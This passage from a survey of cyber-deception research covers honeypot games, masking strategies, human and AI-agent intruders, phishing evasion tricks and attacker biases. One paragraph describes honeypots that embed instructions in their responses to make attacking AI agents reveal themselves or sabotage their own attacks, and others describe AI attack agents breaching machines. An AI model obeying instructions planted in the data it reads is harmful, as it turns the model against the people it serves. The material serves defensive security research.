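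This requirement grows only polynomially, but it is still very large. For ten machines with six features, α = 1, ρ = 0.05, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18 million attacks per configuration, not counting an unknown constant factor. A more direct bound in one step of the proof replaces the fourth powers with squares, which lowers the figure to about 510,000. In simulations, the defender needed far fewer attacks than the theorem requires.

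Intruders who know that the defender is learning may attack machines they don't want, to mislead the defender. Shi and colleagues proved that the error at most triples if the share of false data is no more than ερ/(4αm). In the same example, this limit is one attack in 4,800, which a determined intruder could easily exceed.

Detailed records of skilled intruders are scarce. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) used logs of six attacks that security testers staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency, to infer general preferences, such as how much an attacker cares about erasing evidence. Each attack had 7 to 55 actions. The results matched descriptions of the same attacks. This shows the method can summarise what an attacker did, but not that it can predict which machine the attacker would choose on another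 network.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

Once the defender knows the scores, it still has to minimise the expected loss, Σ f(xᵢ)uᵢ / Σ f(xᵢ), within the budget and the feasible ranges. Shi and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even if each machine has only one yes-or-no feature. Suppose that switching the feature on doubles a machine's score and uses an amount of the budget that differs between machines. Each switch draws some attacks away from the most valuable machine. Choosing the best set of switches within the budget is then a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing which items of different values and weights to pack into a bag with a weight limit.

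The budget and feasible ranges make the problem hard. Without them, a program can solve it by sorting the machines by loss, giving the highest possible score to those below some cut-off and the lowest to the rest, and trying every cut-off. Planning can also be hard in other models. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) shows that placing honeypots well is intractable in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions at most large companies.

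Shi and colleagues therefore approximate. They replace the exponential curve with short straight segments, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can handle. Because the expected loss is a ratio, the program guesses a value v for it and checks whether any affordable configuration makes

Σᵢ f(xᵢ)(uᵢ − v)

negative. If so, a loss below v is possible. In the two-machine example with scores of 1 and 2, a guess of 0.4 gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the defender can get below 0.4. A guess of 0.3 gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so this configuration can't get below 0.3. The program keeps halving the range of possible values until it is narrow enough. With segments of width h, the final loss is within 2h² of the best possible, plus the width of the last range. This method handled 200 machines, while a version that tackled the ratio directly stopped at 20.

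Another theorem covers learning and planning together. If the learned scores are accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε, the final loss is within 8ε of the best possible, plus the planning error. If ε is 10%, 8ε is 0.8, which is useless as a bound in the two-machine example because the loss there is always between 0.1 and 0.8. Lowering this bound to 0.05 would take about 250 times as many observed attacks. Results were better in simulations with up to 20 machines, where the defender's loss was within 10% of the best possible, although the simulated intruders followed the assumed formula.

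### A credit bureau's network

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a credit bureau that has ten machines. Each machine has six binary features: its operating system (Windows or Linux) and whether it offers each of SMTP, NetBIOS, HTTP, SQL and Samba. Changing the apparent operating system costs 5, changing HTTP, SQL or Samba costs 2 each, and changing SMTP or NetBIOS costs 1 each. The budget is 10.

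One intruder wants to steal data and looks for machines with Linux, SMTP and SQL. The intruder chooses at random among the machines that meet the most requirements, which are the five database servers. Three of these have a loss of 0.4 and two have a loss of 0.8. The defender's best plan is to hide SMTP on the two servers with a loss of 0.8 and disguise a mail server, with a loss of only 0.1, as a Linux database server.

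Another intruder wants machines for a botnet and looks for ones running Windows and NetBIOS. Both mail servers match, and so do two application servers with losses of 0.3 each. The defender's best plan is to hide NetBIOS on the application servers.

Shi and colleagues calculated the effect of each plan on the intruder it was meant for. The same rules give its effect on the other intruder, and the effect of combining the cheapest changes:

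| Plan | Cost | Loss to the data thief | Loss to the botnet builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Plan for the data thief | 10 | 0.325 | 0.23 |
| Plan for the botnet builder | 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Hide SMTP on the two most valuable servers and NetBIOS on the application servers | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The plan for the data thief makes the botnet builder slightly more harmful, because the disguised mail server no longer attracts any of the botnet builder's attacks. It also uses 8 of its 10 units on that disguise, which lowers the loss only from 0.40 to 0.325. A defender who might face either intruder would do better with the plan that uses 4 units. The learning method doesn't distinguish between kinds of intruder, so it would produce a plan for an average of the two.

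The plan is also fixed, which is dangerous if the intruder learns it. The two most valuable servers are now the only Linux machines that appear not to offer SMTP. An intruder who knew this could attack one of them every time, causing a loss of 0.8, which is more than with no deception. Shi and colleagues allow for suspicion only through the score, for example by giving a low score to a machine that looks too good to be true. They leave random plans to later work because frequent reconfiguration takes a lot of resources, but a defender could choose a plan at random once and keep it.

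### Hiding features from an intruder who expects it

Defenders can also hide features without falsifying them. *Deception through Half-Truths* (2019) shows that this can give an unsuspecting observer arbitrarily wrong beliefs. In *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games*, Wu, Kamhoua and colleagues (2021) consider a harder case, in which the attacker knows how common each configuration is and how the defender decides what to hide. The attacker sees the remaining features and which ones are missing, then chooses one exploit from a list. That exploit breaks into every machine that meets its requirements.

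In an invented example, a machine worth 1 is equally likely to run Windows, Linux or macOS. The intruder has one exploit for Windows and one for Linux, and hiding the operating system costs 0.05.

| When the defender hides the operating system | Expected damage | Expected cost of hiding | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Only on Windows | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.683 |
| Always | 0.333 | 0.050 | 0.383 |
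| On Windows and Linux | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.367 |

Hiding only Windows achieves nothing, because the intruder can infer Windows from the missing information. Hiding both vulnerable systems forces the intruder to guess between them. The defender doesn't need to hide macOS, since neither exploit works on it.

If hiding features had no cost, hiding all of them would be an optimal strategy for the defender, because extra information never hurts a rational intruder. The hard part of the game is therefore deciding which features are worth the cost of hiding.

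### Training two networks to play the game

An exact solution requires a probability for every mask on every configuration. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ configurations and 2ⁿ masks, so the linear program has 4ⁿ probabilities. That is 4,096 for six features and about a trillion for 20. The program also has a constraint for every strategy the intruder could follow. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of constraints by starting with a few strategies and repeatedly adding the intruder's best response, but the program still grew too fast.

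They therefore trained two neural networks against each other, much as in a GAN. The defender's network receives a machine's true configuration and some random numbers, and outputs a mask. The random numbers let it represent a mixed strategy without listing every mask. The intruder's network receives the visible features and outputs a probability for each exploit. On small problems with one machine, the networks came close to the exact solution:

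| Features | Defender's loss, exact solution | Defender's loss, neural networks | Time, exact solution | Time, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 5.6 s | 1.9 s |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 64 s | 1.9 s |

Larger tests had one machine with up to 80 features, or up to 50 machines with 20 features each. The neural networks needed only about 12 seconds for 50 machines. They gave the defender lower losses than hiding features at random or choosing them one at a time. They also did better than a strategy that ignored the machine's true configuration, often by more than 25%.

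In a case study with 19 exploits, the defender always hid the operating system, which every exploit depended on, and never hid a port that no exploit used. The intruder chose the same exploit 85.7% of the time. It worked on any version of one operating system, as long as a certain port was open. An intruder who can't see much is better off with an exploit that has few requirements.

An exact equilibrium strategy limits the defender's expected loss whatever the intruder does. The trained networks are faster but don't provide this guarantee. Their results show only how the defender fares against one trained intruder, and a better intruder might do more damage. Wu and colleagues compared the networks with exact solutions only for problems with up to six features.

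A defender can check an approximate strategy by measuring its *exploitability*, which is how much more a best-responding intruder gains against it than at equilibrium. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measures this for language models that predict where to put honeypots after a machine leaves a network. Fine-tuning on solved games reduced the exploitability of all six open models. Without fine-tuning, every model tested, including four commercial ones, did worse than a strategy that gave all placements the same probability. But the networks had only 8 to 25 machines, so a program could still solve the games exactly for comparison.

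### How the two models differ

| | Feature Deception Problem | Masking game |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender does | Shows false values | Hides values |
| How the intruder chooses | At random, favouring machines with high scores | By working out which exploit gains most |
| What the intruder knows about the deception | Nothing, unless the score allows for it | How the defender decides what to hide |
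| Defender's strategy | One fixed plan | A random choice of masks |
| Costs | Limited by a budget | Added to the defender's loss |
| Largest test | 200 machines | 50 machines, or 80 features on one machine |
| Guarantee | Near the best loss, if the assumed score formula is right | None for the neural networks |

A plan from the Feature Deception Problem can take advantage of an intruder's habits, but it may fail badly if the intruder changes them. An exact solution to the masking game is safer because it doesn't depend on how clever the intruder is, though it assumes the defender has listed all the exploits. It may be too cautious against an intruder who rarely thinks about deception.

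In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the defender misjudges how rational the intruder is. Their intruder attacks machine j with probability proportional to exp(λUⱼ), where Uⱼ is the expected gain after allowing for possible decoys. The intruder chooses at random when λ is 0 and nearly always makes the best choice when λ is very high.

A standard Stackelberg plan for a perfectly rational intruder often leaves several machines equally attractive to the intruder, and assumes that the intruder will pick the one that is best for the defender. If attacks on two such machines would cause the defender losses of 1 and 5, the expected loss under this assumption is 1, but an intruder who chooses at random causes an average loss of 3.

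Rahman and colleagues used networks of 8 and 16 machines with real vulnerabilities. Planning for an imperfect intruder gave better results in all 144 cases, which combined different assumed and true values of λ. In the main 16-machine game, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. When they rated the same vulnerabilities with an older scoring system, the standard plan's predicted loss was 63, but the resulting loss was about 80. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test in which each game had its own scale. Planning for mistakes was slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against intruders who usually or always made the choice assumed in the standard plan. It therefore seems to be a low-risk precaution for a defender who doesn't know the intruder well.

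### A test on a running network

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on a small but realistic network of eight machines running real services for simulated users. Every five seconds, the defender could isolate a machine, reboot it, monitor it more closely, add a decoy or do nothing. It saw alerts but not the intruder's actions, so part of the program learned to predict the intruder's next move from those alerts. Another part learned how the network behaves, which let the defender practice mostly in simulation.

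One scripted intruder was cautious and left a machine at the first suspicious sign. The other was bold and kept going if the target looked valuable. The losses include both the intruder's progress and the disruption to users:

| Defender | Loss to the cautious intruder | Loss to the bold intruder |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without separate tracking of user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Also without predicting the intruder's moves | 78 | 58 |
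| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

Training took three days on eight copies of the network, enough time for at most about 4,100 attacks. The theorem of Shi and colleagues requires far more, but the defender had only two intruders to learn about, and neither adapted to it. The training data also included the intruders' true actions, which a defender would rarely have for real attacks. Du and Kiekintveld removed parts of the learning method to see what each contributed, but they never removed the decoys, so the improvement may come largely from isolating the right machines at the right time.

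## Do real attackers behave as the models assume?

Most of the intruders in the last two sections were formulas or scripts. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested two-sided deception on people. Each of 48 participants had an hour to attack a simulated network of 40 machines, 20 of them honeypots, and steal files of credit-card PINs. Participants earned 30 points for breaking into a real machine, or 100 if they also stole its file, and lost the same amounts for a honeypot.

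| Condition | Participants | Honeypots look like | Real machines look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 14 | Honeypots | Real machines |
| One-sided deception | 13 | Real machines | Real machines |
| Two-sided deception | 21 | Real machines | Honeypots |

Bao and colleagues' version of the experiment uses the same network, with two 25-minute rounds and only two conditions: no deception and a complete swap of looks.

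Participants typically attacked 12 or 13 machines in every condition. A larger share of their attacks hit honeypots under one-sided deception (p = 0.04) and two-sided deception (p = 0.0001) than under no deception. The difference between the two kinds of deception was not significant (p = 0.25). Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that either kind is better than none.

The results only partly support this. The groups did not differ significantly in successful attacks on honeypots or in points scored, and the difference in thefts from honeypots was borderline (p = 0.053).

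Even the increase in attacks on honeypots may have come from changes in how often attempts failed, rather than from participants being fooled. The count seems to include failed attempts. Disguising a honeypot cut the success rate of an attempt from 100% to 40%, while disguising a real machine raised it from 40% to 80%. If participants had picked machines at random and kept trying each one until they got in, they would have needed an average of 2.5 attempts at a 40% success rate and 1.25 at 80%. Honeypots would then have received 29% of attempts without deception, 50% with one-sided deception and 67% with two-sided deception.

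The sample was also small, and the participants weren't professionals. They had passed a short quiz on security, and about three quarters had taken a course in it. With 13 to 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between one-sided and two-sided deception. It also didn't test the strategies derived from the Feature Selection Game, because the disguises had no cost and every machine of a given kind got the same disguise.

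The participants did not behave much like the game's rational intruder. More than half said they had relied on a command that estimated whether a machine was a decoy, although the instructions gave its reliability as only 50%. If that means it was right half the time, it was no better than guessing. They also used the command often, even though they said it wasn't worth the ten seconds it took.

The possibility of decoys can hinder professional attackers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers, who attack organisations' systems to test them. Those who knew there might be deception made less progress with more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. In simulations of the Feature Selection Game, by contrast, intruders who expected deception did better than naive ones. But those intruders also knew how often each kind of machine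 had each feature, so they could act on their suspicion. Without that knowledge, a warning may only make an intruder hesitate.

### How phishers get past detectors

Research on evasion usually assumes that attackers use a learning method to search for a disguise. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom do this. Part of their evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector that runs several image classifiers on screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 brands whose websites phishers imitated most, and it passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

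The phishers used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. They restyled the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. These changes are large and visible, so the distance limits used in image research would rule them out. They fit the cost models much better, because a phisher can make them quickly and only needs the victim to keep trusting the page.

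Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't be certain how the phishers found these tricks. The sample also contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. If a phisher had used gradients to make the detector confidently accept a page, the analysts would never have seen it. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

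Deployed systems make it harder for attackers to use learning methods. Before a classifier at Facebook evaluates the content of a post, other parts of the system check whether a program is posting it, whether the account is genuine, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which check it failed. Rapid automated queries, which many of the attacks in earlier sections need, are among the first things the system blocks.

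Query counts also say little about how much work an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector:

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
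| 4th | 9,982 | Probably mostly automated |

The winners used the fewest queries but needed a lot of expertise. They spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how others did, so they worked less than that figure suggests. The team that used 31 times as many queries may have done the least work. A cost model that counts queries but not skilled work would rank these attacks in the wrong order.

More recent work has not overturned the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese rather than new observations. Attackers have adopted AI for other purposes. According to Roh and colleagues, the attack framework ARTEX came out in July 2026, and by late August criminals and spies were using it, in some cases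 gaining privileged access within hours of choosing a target. But ARTEX automates the break-in and does not calculate a disguise that a particular classifier will accept.

Defenders still can't ignore stronger attacks. An attacker who minimises effort uses the easiest trick that works, and a day or two of work was enough to evade most of the phishing detectors that Allagan and colleagues tested. If better detectors caught phishing pages with blurred or cropped logos, attackers would have reason to try the next easiest method. The prevalence of simple tricks is therefore evidence about today's detectors as much as about attackers.

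An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search automatically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. A defence that only makes gradients hard to compute would not stop this.

It still seems clear that a defender with limited money should first stop the tricks attackers already use, then test against stronger ones to find out what could come next. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, not calculating an adversarial example. Language models can write software, so they could reduce this cost.

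### What language models make cheaper

A language model can easily change any feature that consists of text or code, for example by rewording a phishing message a thousand times, correcting its grammar, or rewriting the code of a page. But it can't make a domain older, give it years of visitors, or supply the phone numbers that platforms require for new accounts. Checking a domain's age therefore still helps detect attacks, even though checking for clumsy wording has become much less useful.

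This doesn't protect a detector that uses both kinds of feature. In the study by Allagan and colleagues, the cheapest disguises consisted mostly of easy changes. If software halved the price of those changes, evasion should cost about half as much, even though the price of an old domain would stay the same.

Phishers can get an old domain by breaking into an established website, so old domains could also become cheaper to get if AI agents make break-ins cheaper. Phishers could then more easily acquire features that nobody can fake directly, such as a domain's age.

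Defenders save money too. Roh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 plan the decoys for each web application, which typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes. In one version of the defence, a language model also added new decoys during an attack, for a further $1.80 to $1.90. But the defender still has to pay for servers to run an isolated copy of every application, where redirected intruders are sent.

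Inspecting machines has become cheap as well. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having an AI agent check a machine for known vulnerabilities at 0.2 to 0.3 cents, or $2 to $3 for 1,000 machines. At that price, a real intruder can afford to examine far more features than the Feature Selection Game assumes.

### AI agents among decoys

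Xie and colleagues also tested how an AI intruder should divide a limited budget between real machines and honeypots. The agent used o3-mini, an old and inexpensive OpenAI model, to attack 20 machines, 8 of which were honeypots. Its budget for running the model was between $1 and $5.

Before attacking, a detector compared each machine's network responses with those of known honeypots. It rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. The agent then ranked the rest by this score:

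b · V − (1 − b) · 0.438 − μ · (money already spent on the machine).

Here b is how genuine the machine looks and V is how serious its vulnerability is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number 0.438 is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and μ changes with how fast the agent is spending. A machine with the most serious vulnerability (V = 1) that looks only slightly genuine (b = 0.55) starts with a score of 0.35. A second machine with V = 0.8 and b = 0.7 starts with 0.43, so the agent attacks the second machine first.

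When the agent ranked machines by vulnerability alone, only 3 of its first 5 choices were real on average, compared with 3.75 if it chose at random. Honeypots often advertise serious weaknesses as bait, which probably explains why choosing the weakest machines does worse than chance. With the full score, which also takes account of b, 4.83 of the first 5 were real.

The effect on actual break-ins was smaller. Over three runs with $5 per run, the agent broke into 11 real machines. An agent that divided its budget equally among the machines broke into 9, and one that picked targets at random broke into 7. With $1 per run, each agent broke into one machine. Differences this small over three runs could easily be due to luck.

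Another check had a clearer effect. Once inside, the agent tested whether the machine behaved like a working computer and could send data to an outside server. This cut the average amount wasted on a honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04. However, Xie and colleagues had set up the network so that only real machines could contact the server. Many companies restrict outgoing connections from real servers too, so the agent might abandon real machines there by mistake. Where the check works, a honeypot can still raise an alarm but wastes little of the intruder's money.

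This agent acts on its suspicions because its designers wrote a rule that makes it, but other agents often don't. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, the attackers' instructions advised scepticism towards conveniently placed shortcuts. ARTEX still fell for planted secrets in 30 tasks, and in 20 of those it had found no working exploit, so the decoys alone had misled it. Roh and colleagues also mention a study in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. Game models don't allow for this, because a player who believes that a machine is fake always takes that belief into account.

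Knowing what to look for makes a large difference. The experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues covered three models and 1,544 attack reports. Explaining the known signs of a honeypot helped most with honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, where it raised correct identification from 11% to 97%. Two existing attack agents without this explanation also usually failed to recognise honeypots. The games' assumption that intruders know what honeypots look like was therefore wrong for these agents as supplied, but a longer prompt was enough to make it nearly right, so a defender should not count on attack agents remaining this easy to deceive.

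An intruder who recognises a honeypot may also do more harm than the games assume. In most of them, the intruder just avoids it. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an intruder can instead attack it. They disabled one widely used honeypot while it still appeared to be running, and made another give out false information. A defender who trusts a honeypot's records could then be worse off than one who has no honeypot.

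Defenders don't always play their best response either. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that identified 7,605 honeypots by sending each a single message. Their owners had not updated 27% of them in the previous 31 months. The equilibrium strategies in earlier sections describe a defender who keeps adjusting features to match the real machines, which owners who leave honeypots without updates for that long are unlikely to do.

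Decoys can also exploit weaknesses that only AI agents have. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes honeypots from late 2024 whose responses contained instructions meant to make the attacking agent reveal what it was or sabotage its own attack. A person would ignore such text. A decoy's success against people is therefore a poor guide to its success against agents, and vice versa.

Ordinary decoys don't always protect a target that remains reachable. Roh and colleagues report that AgentTrap, which places fake web addresses next to the vulnerable one, reduced the success rate of AI attackers only from 95.8% to 79.2%. When an attack fails, the decoys may not be the reason. In one trial by Ghifiardi, a group of agents sent 90 requests for protected records, all to an address that didn't exist, so they would have obtained nothing even from an undefended server.

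### People who misjudge gains and losses

An intruder can also make predictable mistakes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed *prospect theory*, which describes how people evaluate risky choices. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to change the model of strategic classification.

The simplest change is *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss feels larger than an equal gain. Lv and colleagues multiply losses by 2.25, and they count the cost of changing features as a loss. In the earlier example, the lender wanted to accept everyone with a score of at least 60. It set the pass mark at 64 because rational applicants would add up to 4 points, at $10 each, for an acceptance worth $40. To a loss-averse applicant, each point feels like it costs $22.50, so only one is worth adding. The lender should have set the pass mark at 61, because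 at 64 applicants with 60, 61 or 62 points give up, and it turns away people it wanted to accept.

Lv and colleagues call this *over-defence*. The opposite mistake, *under-defence*, occurs when people change their features more than a rational person would, for example because they overestimate their chances. Prospect theory represents this with a function that turns the true probability p into the probability that people act on:

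w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A 5% chance counts as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68% when γ = 0.7, the default value in Lv and colleagues' work. Suppose a fraudster can pay $3 for a 5% chance of gaining $40. A rational fraudster wouldn't try, because the attempt is worth $2 on average. One who treats the chance as 11% would value it at about $4.40 and go ahead. But if the same fraudster is also loss-averse, the $3 feels like $6.75 and the attempt no longer seems worthwhile. The biases can cancel out, so a defender has to know how strong each one is.

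The last change concerns expectations. Each person has a *reference point*, r, a rough estimate between 0 and 1 of how close they already are to acceptance. The full formula for how attractive a change seems is

w(p) · (1 − r)^0.8 − 2.25 · w(1 − p) · r^0.7 − 2.25 · λ · cost^0.7,

where p is the chance of acceptance after the change and λ sets how much cost matters. Someone who expected to fail (r = 0) has everything to gain and nothing to lose. For this person, going from certain rejection to certain acceptance is worth 1. For someone who felt close to acceptance (r = 0.8), it is worth 2.2, mainly because rejection would feel like a loss. People who think they are far from the pass mark are therefore more likely to give up, even if they could afford to reach it.

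Lv and colleagues trained one classifier for rational people and another for people who follow this formula. These are the accuracies on three of their datasets:

| Task | Rational people, classifier trained for rational people | Rational people, classifier trained for biased people | Biased people, classifier trained for rational people | Biased people, classifier trained for biased people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
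| Predicting card default | 76.1% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Predicting income | 78.5% | 75.3% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Detecting spam | 83.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 89.3% |

Training the classifier to expect biased people helped a great deal when people were biased, and did little harm when they were rational. But the people in this experiment were simulated, with the kinds of biases the new classifier was designed for. The results show that knowing how people will respond helps, but they aren't evidence that real applicants or fraudsters have these biases.

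A defender could estimate the biases from data on how people's features changed, but this requires both the original and the altered features. A lender may have an applicant's earlier credit scores, but a spam filter's owner rarely sees the message that a spammer would have sent without the filter.

It is also unclear whether skilled attackers have the same biases as other people. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, collected data that could help answer this in three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. In two of the experiments, the network contained triggers for particular biases. One trigger was a file of notes about credentials that offered a faster way in than another route, but with a higher risk of detection. A loss-averse attacker should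 prefer the slower route. The other experiment had no triggers, but it also differed in details such as how often participants answered questions about their reasoning, so comparing the experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the triggers.

Bias may also vary with ability. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) reports a statistical link between the skills of attackers in this project and their answers to psychological questionnaires. A defence designed around the average participant could therefore fail against the most skilled attackers, who may do the most damage.

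Another bias the project studied is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already spent on it. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) models an attacker who continues with a machine as long as

expected reward ≥ −λ · effort already spent.

A rational attacker has λ = 0 and stops when the expected reward becomes negative. With λ = 0.1, an attacker who has spent $50 worth of effort will continue even when the expected loss is as much as $5. A defender could exploit this with a decoy that reveals a little more at each step, because every step makes it harder for the attacker to leave.

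The same decoy might fail against the agent that Xie and colleagues built. The agent's score for a machine falls as it spends more money there, so it has the opposite tendency and becomes more likely to move on the longer it is stuck.
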